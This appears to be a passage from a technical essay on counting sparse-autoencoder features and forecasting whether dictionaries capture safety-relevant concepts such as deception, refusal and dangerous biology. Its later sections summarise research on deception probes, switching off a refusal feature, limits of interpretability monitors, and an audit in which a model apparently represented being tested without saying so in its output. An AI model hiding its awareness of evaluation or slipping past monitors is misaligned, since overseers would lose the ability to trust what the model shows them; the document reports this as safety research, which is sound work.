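No published study appears to have trained the same model on different number ranges and counted the dimensions it used. Line breaking would suit such an experiment. Researchers could train identical small transformers on text with maximum line widths of 150, 300, 600 and 1,200 characters, with the same number of examples for each character count. Suppose a model needed six dimensions at 150. At 1,200 it would need about eight or nine if the number of dimensions grew in proportion to the logarithm of the range, and 48 if it grew in proportion to the range itself.

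Researchers could count these dimensions by finding the smallest number they have to replace to move the line break to a chosen position. This would be a better measure than the share of variance, since the small ripples that separate neighbouring counts may contribute very little variance. Researchers would also have to report the counting error, because a model could keep the number of dimensions constant by counting less precisely.

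Vocabulary is harder to vary, because a different tokenizer also changes the length of the text and how often each token occurs. One solution is to replace each token at random with one of several interchangeable copies. Using five copies makes the vocabulary five times larger but adds no information to the text except the random choice, which raises the loss by ln 5. In a second version, the choice of copy would depend on the topic of the text, so the model would have to learn how the copies differ. Training both versions at several widths would show how much wider the layer must be to reach the same loss after subtracting the part due to random choice. If overlap between token directions is the only obstacle, the first version should need a layer only a few percent wider. Any additional width in the second version would be needed to learn what distinguishes the copies.

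## Whether features can be counted reliably

Researchers can list the possible features for modular addition but not for a language model, where most counts come from sparse autoencoders. The number of latents in a sparse autoencoder is chosen by the person who trains it. To find a law of growth, researchers need a count that doesn't simply reflect that choice.

### Choosing the dictionary size

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on models from the GPT-4 family. Their method, TopK, keeps the k strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. The experimenter therefore chooses both k and the dictionary size, n.

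The error in reconstructing the activations followed a smooth formula. Part of it is a floor that depends only on k, and the rest falls as the dictionary grows, in proportion to

n^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k)

With 32 active latents, each doubling of the dictionary removes about 11 percent of the error above the floor, whether the dictionary has ten thousand latents or ten million. The formula's curve doesn't flatten at any particular dictionary size, so the error can't be used to tell when a dictionary is complete. If GPT-4 had five million features, for example, one might expect the curve to flatten beyond five million latents.

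Larger models in the family needed more latents to reach the same error with 32 active. This may be because larger models have more features. They may also have more features active at once, in which case a limit of 32 active latents would raise their error more at any dictionary size.

Even the largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, left out much of the information in GPT-4's activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

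The number of latents in use also depends on training technique. In large dictionaries, many latents stop activating. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's dictionary were live, while two changes to the training method reduced the share of dead latents in the GPT-4 dictionary to 7 percent. An infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, by having a separate latent for every possible state of the layer, but its size would provide no information about the model.

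### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, one latent often splits into several narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents for words starting with L in a dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B, one for uppercase L and one for lowercase l. These could reasonably be counted as one feature or two.

Absorption is harder to notice. The word "short" should activate one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short". Because training penalises the number of active latents, the autoencoder can lower its loss by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent inactive on that word. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active latent, but the general latent now represents "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'".

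Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma. The general latent was active on most S words but inactive on "short", where the narrower latent supplied the missing direction. Deleting the narrower latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but not if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from it. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average absorption rates of up to about 35 percent, which rise as dictionaries get larger and sparser.

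*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a form of splitting in which the general latent becomes a leftover category for whatever the specific latents don't cover. Training favours such categories because they don't overlap with the specific ones. Two dictionaries can therefore have the same number of latents and still divide the same concepts differently. If a dictionary is too small, one latent may merge several features.

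### Dictionaries of different sizes

Larger dictionaries can also combine features that smaller ones represent separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can cover these with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, only one of which is active for a blue square. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary because fewer latents are active at once, even though the network represents six features.

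Leask and colleagues moved latents from large dictionaries into smaller ones to see what the larger dictionaries add. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so they contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse because they duplicated latents already there. They also trained a second autoencoder on the latents' directions, and it split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

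Ignoring duplicates may not produce a stable count. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger dictionary are new concepts. If that share held at every step, a dictionary of 1,000 latents that doubled ten times would have about a million latents and 683,000 distinct concepts. The corrected count would still be nearly proportional to the dictionary size.

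### Agreement between training runs

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ if their training starts from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose compared pairs of such dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). Each latent has one direction for detecting a feature and another for writing it into the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if both directions matched the same latent in the other dictionary, with a similarity of at least 0.7 out of 1. Only 30 percent of about 131,000 latents were shared for the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent of 32,768 for the much smaller Pythia 160M. On Pythia, larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents.

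Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. Applied to Pythia's layer, the same method would give about 78,000 features, which is 32,768 divided by the overlap of 0.42. This estimate assumes that every feature is equally likely to appear in any run, in which case only about 1 percent of one dictionary's latents should be missing from all eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries and found that about 35 percent were missing. The nine dictionaries contained over 100,000 latents that appeared only once, and the trend suggested that further runs would add more.

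The latents that differ between runs may not matter much. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. Deleting unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many of them as they did stable ones.

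The directions of the unstable latents differed from run to run but lay in much the same subspace, so matching latents individually understates how much they had in common. In an artificial example where 20 features shared a two-dimensional plane, the autoencoders found the plane but learned different directions within it. In such a case, the number of dimensions is reproducible but the number of latents is fairly arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable latent.

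The number of stable latents still depends on the tool. All the dictionaries in the table have 16,384 latents and describe the same layer.

| Type of autoencoder | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 62 | 83% | 13,300 | 50 |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 10,100 | 870 |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 8,600 | 1,600 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 10,200 | 560 |

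The most reproducible type of sparse autoencoder gives the highest count of stable latents but the worst reconstruction. Longer training made TopK autoencoders more stable only up to a point, and about 8 percent of their latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. In an artificial task with 16 features, TopK dictionaries of exactly 16 latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.97. On language models, the average similarity between runs reached 0.80. They also adapt a theorem under which two dictionaries that reconstruct suitable data perfectly, with the same number of active latents, must be identical apart from order and scale. But the theorem compares dictionaries of equal size, so it can't show which size is right. With three active latents, the guarantee also requires 940,800 examples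 for a dictionary of 16 latents and about 10²⁴ for one of 16,384, though their artificial experiment succeeded with 50,000.

An average similarity can also make dictionaries look more alike than they are. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, both directions gave the same partner for 67 percent of latents at 5 million tokens, but only 2 percent passed the strict test that Paulo and Belrose used. At 50 million tokens, 29 percent passed, although the reconstruction was already close to the reference. In one pair with a similarity of about 0.5, one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

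These figures may even be too favourable. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights.

### Latents spent on feature manifolds

Curved features cause a more systematic error. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat a dictionary as a limited supply of latents to divide among features. If feature i occurs at rate pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

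p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when feature i is active. For a simple feature that is either present or absent, the first latent removes almost all the loss it can and a second adds nothing. A dictionary of N latents then finds the N most common features, much as a network learns the most useful skills first in the quantization model.

An autoencoder can keep using more latents to represent the same feature manifold. In autoencoders trained on points around a circle, each extra latent let the others cover a shorter arc and slightly reduced the loss, until the circle had dozens of latents.

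To find out when this becomes a problem, they assume that occurrence rates fall as 1/i^(1+α) and that the loss on each feature falls as 1/n^β. One more latent for feature i then lowers the total loss by about βpᵢ/nᵢ^(1+β). In the best allocation this gain is equal for all features, since otherwise moving a latent would help. Solving for nᵢ gives a number of latents proportional to

1/i^((1+α)/(1+β))

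If β is less than α, the exponent is above 1, and these terms add up to a finite total even over infinitely many features. The most common features therefore take up a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary is, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, making the dictionary 100 times as large yields 29 times as many features. If β is greater than α, the number of features found stays proportional to N.

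A single manifold is enough to cause this. In a simulation with α = 0.5, the most common feature was a manifold with a small β and all the others were simple. A dictionary of 100 million latents used 97 million of them on the manifold and found only 3 million features. A β of 0.1 gives roughly this result, because at that value the 97-millionth latent on the manifold lowers the loss about as much as the first latent for the 3-millionth feature.

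Two exponents determine whether real dictionaries behave like this, and nobody has measured them well. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, which is small enough for the problem to occur. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature can be weak or strong, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. The latents then acted as ordinary axes, with one latent for each direction and another for its opposite. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the problem arising in practice.

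Their estimate of α is less convincing. In two public dictionaries for Gemma, latent activation rates fell with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, and from these they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, so these slopes would make α negative and put the dictionaries in the harmless range. Splitting and absorption also distort the rates.

They also looked for large groups of latents with nearly parallel directions, which a crowded manifold should produce. They found few in Gemma and more in Inception-v1, an image model, but the latents there might be duplicates. They leave the question open.

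In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report a milder version of the problem in a language model. They trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week. The autoencoders used considerably more latents to cover a manifold than the manifold has dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. The ten latents that cover the six-dimensional curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit this pattern. These results show that counting latents overstates the number of manifolds, but they do not show that a larger dictionary would keep adding latents to the same manifold.

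### The entropy count

The soft count of Bereska and colleagues, the exponential of the entropy, gives heavily used latents more weight. A latent's share pᵢ is its total activation over many inputs divided by the total for all latents, and the number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose four latents have shares of 50, 25, 15 and 10 percent. H is then 1.21 and F is about 3.3. Adding a thousand latents that hardly ever activate would barely change F, so F is much less sensitive to dead and very rare latents than a plain count of latents is.

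F is still sensitive to splitting. If the first latent splits into two with 25 percent each, F rises to 4.7, although the network has not changed. In general, splitting a latent with share s into m equal parts multiplies F by m^s. If every latent splits into two equal parts, F doubles.

The researchers tested the measure on 100 toy models that each compressed 20 features into five neurons. Counts from the autoencoder's activations correlated at r = 0.94 with counts from the toy models' own weights. This correlation shows that the method ranks networks well, but it doesn't show that its counts are accurate, since a method that always gave double the right count would have a correlation of 1.

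They then checked whether the count levels off as the dictionary grows. They trained networks with 64 neurons on three odd-or-even tasks of four bits each, like those used to test the quantization model. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the count reached a plateau as the dictionary grew to 16 times the layer's width. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising, and with a penalty of 10 most features vanished. The plateau is encouraging, but it depends on the researcher's choice of penalty.

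The best evidence that feature counts can be meaningful comes from transformers that reverse or sort sequences. Hand-built transformers and those trained from scratch both had about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting, even though the hand-built reversal network had 45 dimensions. When the researchers compressed the networks, performance began to fall once there were fewer dimensions than effective features. They suggest that superposition couldn't make up for the lost dimensions because these tasks keep most features active on every input.

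In a network learning addition modulo 53, the feature count fell sharply when the network began to answer unseen sums correctly. The count also correlated at 0.91 with a separate measure of the network's complexity. These results support using the count to detect a change during training. But the count may not match the number of Fourier frequencies the network uses, because every frequency is active on every input, while a sparse autoencoder assumes that only a few features are active on each input.

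Their experiments on image classifiers test the effect of task size most directly, by varying the number of classes. They measured how the feature count changed with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause mistakes. With two classes, the count rose by up to 100 percent, and with ten it fell by up to 60 percent. Networks with eight hidden neurons lost features regardless of the number of classes, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes.

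The researchers conclude that spare capacity lets a network add features for protection, while a demanding task forces it to use fewer. Some results didn't fit this explanation. For example, networks with two classes had fewer features than networks with three. Each figure is also measured relative to the same network under ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't show how the number of features grows with the number of classes.

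### Comparing counts across task sizes

Some researchers doubt that a true number exists. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective, and Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. In the coloured shapes example, a list of six latents and a list of nine can describe the same network equally well.

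But the stable latents in a trained network must reflect something it has learned, because the stable share fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many latents in that untrained network still got high scores for having a clear explanation.

Bereska and colleagues argue that counts are valid for comparing networks if the autoencoder's settings stay the same. The dictionary size, the penalty, the training run and the choice of inputs all affect their count, but a method that overcounts every network's features by 50% would still correctly show that one network has twice as many as another.

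Comparing feature counts across networks works only if the error is the same for every network, which is unlikely when tasks differ in size. Suppose one network has 1,000 features, another has 10,000, and a researcher uses a dictionary of 4,000 latents for both. The first network's features can split until they fill the dictionary, while the second network's features don't fit, so both counts may come out near 4,000, hiding the tenfold difference. If the researcher instead uses a dictionary ten times as large for the larger task, splitting could produce a tenfold rise in the count even if the two networks had the same number of features.

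To measure a growth law with autoencoders, researchers would need the feature count to plateau at every task size, and to plateau at about the same level when the penalty and the random start change. Toy models of superposition are suitable for checking this because researchers can set the true number of features and raise it from 1,000 to 10,000 without changing how many are active at once.

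## Forecasting how many features go to safety-relevant concepts

Safety researchers want to find the features for a few concepts, such as deception, refusal or dangerous biology, and rarely need a model's total number of features. It would help them to know in advance how many features a model has for these concepts and how large a dictionary has to be to contain them. These need separate forecasts because a model may represent a concept for which the dictionary has no latent.

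Even very large dictionaries can lack latents for concepts that appear in the model's answers. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

Forecasting is useful mainly because it shows how strongly a failed search suggests that a model lacks a concept. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model represents some concept, and then finds no latent for it. If the dictionary has latents for 95 percent of the concepts the model represents, that probability drops to about 5 percent. If the recovery rate is 60 percent, as for the boroughs, the probability drops only to about 29 percent, and if the rate is 10 percent, only to about 47 percent.

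### Whether the model represents the concept

For the first forecast, the utility ranking implies that a layer gains a rare feature once the feature's utility (occurrence rate times variance explained) exceeds that of the weakest common feature the layer holds. Suppose the most useful common feature has ten million times the utility of the rare concept's main feature, and the utilities of the common features fall as 1/rank^s.

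| Exponent s | Critical width for the rare concept |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 3,200 |
| 1.5 | about 46,000 |
| 1.1 | about 2.3 million |

A layer of width 4,096 would therefore represent the concept if s were 2, but not if it were 1.5. The rule also predicts how many features the concept gets. If the concept's features lose utility at the same rate as the common ones, their number is roughly the layer's width divided by the critical width. With s at 2, a layer of width 16,384 would have about five features for the concept.

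The rule's predictions held for the artificial tasks in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, but the researchers had chosen the rule's inputs themselves. For a concept like deception, all of those inputs are uncertain.

The occurrence rate depends on what counts as an occurrence. A model could learn about deception from texts that use the word "lie", from novels in which a character hides something, or from advertisements that mislead without mentioning deception. One of these kinds of text could easily be a thousand times more common than another, which would change the critical width by a factor of 32 if s is 2 and 100 if s is 1.5.

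The variance explained is even harder to estimate. In a language model, the nearest equivalent is how much a feature improves predictions when the concept is present. Knowing that a speaker is lying might greatly improve predictions of a few words but not help with the rest of the page. Researchers could measure this by deleting the feature and seeing how much worse the predictions get, but they would have to find the feature first, so they couldn't use this method to forecast.

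Fine-tuning then changes a concept's occurrence rate. A polite refusal to help with a crime is rare in web text but common in the conversations that developers use to train an assistant. If fine-tuning raised the concept's utility 100,000-fold, the critical width in the table's first row would fall from 3,200 to 10. This assumes that fine-tuning could rearrange the whole layer, but fine-tuning is usually much too short to do so. But *Why Larger Models Learn More* cites work in which further training gave small models abilities they had failed to learn from their original data, so a forecast based on web text alone could be badly wrong.

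Because of superposition, a layer narrower than the critical width might still represent the concept. The rule can therefore give some reason to expect a feature for dangerous biology, but little reason to rule one out.

### The chance of a dedicated latent

The forecast about the dictionary has better evidence. The Anthropic researchers picked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), each named by a single word with few other meanings. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt ending in each word and took the five latents that responded most strongly. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a human rater judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept. The researchers then compared the results with how often the word appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data.

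They did this for dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Common elements almost always had a latent and rarely mentioned ones did not, and larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. For each dictionary, the chance of finding a latent passed 50 percent at an occurrence rate slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so it reached 50 percent for concepts that appear slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. When they rescaled the occurrence rates by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

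By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If learning a concept took 1,000 occurrences, learning one this rare would also require a trillion tokens of training text.

The researchers worked out this pattern after training all three dictionaries, but it would have made a fairly good forecast. Someone with only the two smaller dictionaries could have predicted the halfway point of the largest, provided they also knew that almost two thirds of its latents would be dead. If they had used the nominal count of 34 million latents instead, they would have expected it to reach concepts about three times rarer than it did.

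The experiment has two limits that matter for safety. It can't show whether a concept has to be common in Sonnet's training text or in the dictionary's, because the two were very similar. The concepts were also all easy to name. "Bismuth" is one word with one meaning, but no single word marks the passages that involve deception.

### How much larger a dictionary a rarer concept needs

The same relationship follows from the model of Michaud and colleagues, in which a dictionary of N latents finds the N most common features. If occurrence rates fall as 1/i^(1+α), where i is a feature's rank, the rarest feature it finds has a rate proportional to

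1/N^(1+α)

To reach a concept ten times rarer, this has to fall by a factor of ten, so N has to grow by a factor of

10^(1/(1+α))

That is about 8 if α is 0.1. The answer depends heavily on α, and estimates of α disagree. Michaud and colleagues mention that α might equal the exponent at which a language model's loss falls with its number of parameters. Two well-known studies found values of 0.07 and 0.34 for that exponent. The slopes of the activation rates in two Gemma dictionaries imply a negative α. The table shows the growth in dictionary size that each slope implies.

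| Basis for the slope | Rates fall as rank to the power | Latents for a concept 10 times rarer | Latents for a concept 1,000 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss exponent of 0.34 | −1.34 | 5.6 times as many | 170 times as many |
| α of 0.1 | −1.10 | 8.1 | 530 |
| Zipf's law for words | −1.00 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Gemma dictionary, 16,000 latents | −0.74 | 22 | 11,000 |
| Gemma dictionary, 32,000 latents | −0.57 | 57 | 180,000 |

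The Claude dictionaries are closest to the middle row, since their halfway points moved roughly in proportion to the number of live latents. The Anthropic researchers also suggested a link with Zipf's law, under which the millionth most common item is a tenth as common as the hundred-thousandth. The two bottom rows are probably the least reliable, because splitting and absorption change how often latents activate.

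Feature manifolds break the rule. When β, the exponent for how fast extra latents reduce the loss on a manifold, is less than α, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). The rarest of them then has a rate proportional to 1/N^(1+β), so α drops out and a concept ten times rarer needs

10^(1/(1+β))

times as many latents. With α at 0.5, the simple rule gives 4.6. If manifolds have a β of 0.05, the figure is 9.0, and for a concept 1,000 times rarer it is 720 instead of 100. In the simulation where one manifold left room for only 3 million features among 100 million latents, the rarest feature found was almost 200 times as common as the rarest one the simple rule would predict.

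This also means that the Claude results can't show whether manifolds are a problem. Having to grow a dictionary tenfold to reach concepts ten times rarer is consistent with simple features and an α near 0, but also with a dictionary full of manifolds and a β near 0. The difference hardly matters for a forecast, as long as the observed pattern continues at larger sizes, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to make dictionaries more efficient.

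### Dictionaries for one subject

Instead of training a billion latents to capture one concept, one can make the concept more common in the dictionary's training text. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, but all its mentions fall within a thousandth of the text, it appears once in a million tokens there. A dictionary trained only on that part should need about a million live latents instead of a billion.

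Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried this with a dictionary of 16,384 latents for the language model Gemma 2B. They started from 9,200 tokens of physics papers, used a search model to find similar passages in a large collection of web pages, and trained the dictionary further on the 13.9 million tokens they found. The retrained dictionary reconstructed the model's activations on physics text better than the same dictionary further trained on general web pages. It also had latents for more of the rare words in physics papers, without being any larger. They counted a word as having a latent if at least one latent strongly promoted it, which is a rough test because a latent can promote a word without representing the concept behind it.

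They also changed the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so rare concepts have little effect on it. Their version multiplies each loss L by a constant t and exponentiates it, then averages the results, takes the logarithm and divides by t. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2, but with t at 10 the new objective gives 2.93, close to the larger loss. Training therefore concentrates on the examples the dictionary reconstructs worst. The dictionaries covered more rare concepts, though their latents gave less precise control over each one.

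Muhamed and colleagues used specialised dictionaries to remove information about gender from a small model that guessed people's professions from their biographies. This raised accuracy by 12.5 percent for the group on which the model was least accurate. The researchers name deception as a possible use, but their experiments covered only physics, toxic text and biographies.

Deception would be harder because someone has to supply the initial examples. Passages about liars are easy to collect, but they may not activate the same features as a model's own attempt to mislead a user. The physics experiment is slight evidence for this concern. Going over the initial examples repeatedly improved the dictionary on physics papers but made it worse on physics questions written as instructions, probably because the dictionary had adapted to the style of the papers.

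### Counts for deception and refusal

Published counts for safety-relevant concepts are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Anthropic researchers reported three latents in Claude 3 Sonnet connected with unsafe code, including one for backdoors and one for programming errors, and several connected with sycophancy. These counts are not totals, because the dictionaries were too large to inspect in full and the researchers searched them with prompts about each topic. The latent for errors responded to misspelled variables, division by zero and invalid inputs in several programming languages, but the researchers suspected that many other error features existed. They also cautioned that such features are not by themselves a reason to think a model is more dangerous. That seems right, since a model needs some representation of deception to follow the plot of a detective story.

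The number for deception is much larger. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had language models write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of argument, deleted the direction it used, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until new classifiers did no better than chance, which took about 20 rounds for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

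A single feature could keep the procedure going for 20 rounds, so these results don't show that the models have 20 and 100 features for deception. A classifier never finds the true direction exactly. If it is 60 degrees off, deleting the direction it found leaves 87 percent of the signal, and 20 rounds with the same error still leave about 6 percent. Classifiers also started from higher accuracy in the larger models, 80 to 90 percent compared with less than 70 percent in the smallest, so there was more signal to remove. Boxo and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may not be deceiving anyone when it argues for a wrong answer because the prompt told it to.

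The smallest published count of refusal features is one. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. Adding a sentence that suggested the user would do something harmful with the answer lowered accuracy to 48 percent. Features that detect harm were interacting with a refusal feature in the model's attention heads, and this drew attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing that one feature brought accuracy back up to 93 percent. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat this as an early result.

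Even so, it answers a clearer question than the classifier experiment. It shows that one refusal feature had to change to restore most of the right answers, whereas the classifier experiment counted 100 directions from which someone could still extract some information. An engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour needs the smaller number. The larger number is more relevant for proving that a model has no way left to represent deception, although it probably overstates the number of separate features.

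### Concepts built from common features

All these forecasts assume that a rare concept has its own features, which may be wrong. The Anthropic researchers pointed out that a model with features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" doesn't need another for New York City. A model might likewise represent dangerous biology with features for viruses, laboratory methods and intent to harm. If each appeared in one token in a thousand, independently of the others, all three would occur together once in a billion tokens. By the rule from the Claude dictionaries, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have one for the combination, but a few thousand should be enough to have one for each part.

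Work on individual neurons gives this idea some support. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched off neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B to see which ones it needed to recall a fact. They usually had to switch off many before the model got the fact wrong, and most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. One neuron promoted the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so the model evidently uses it for two facts that have almost nothing else in common.

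If dangerous concepts are combinations of other features, forecasting how many features each one gets makes little sense, because none has features of its own. The component features might be easier to find because they are common, but the dangerous concepts would be harder to recognise. A vaccine researcher's question would also activate the features for viruses and laboratory methods, so a monitor would have to learn which combinations matter. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests this directly for lies by comparing ordinary linear classifiers with one restricted to two directions, called "truth" and "polarity", and with nonlinear classifiers that can detect combinations.

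Refusal can be rare in the data and still matter a great deal to the finished model. An assistant that has learned to refuse harmful requests probably has strong features for doing so. Because refusals are rare on the web, a dictionary trained on web text could easily miss those features, even though a single one can change whether the model refuses. Training the dictionary on conversations with the assistant would help, and forecasts for such concepts should use how often they occur in those conversations.

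### Safety work without a complete list

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but it now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The reasons include the difficulty of giving a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and practical needs such as investigating real incidents and monitoring models that increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

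*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that doesn't need a dictionary. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Because words combine freely, the first copy can describe a one-in-a-billion concept without having a latent for it. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

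This method doesn't require choosing a dictionary size, but a similar forecasting problem remains. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, so a description may omit a concept that accounts for little of an activation, even if that concept matters a great deal for safety. An analyst who finds no sign of deception in a thousand descriptions would still need to know how often the method mentions deception when it is present. According to Lindsey's update, tools of this kind already form the basis of monitors at Anthropic but are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
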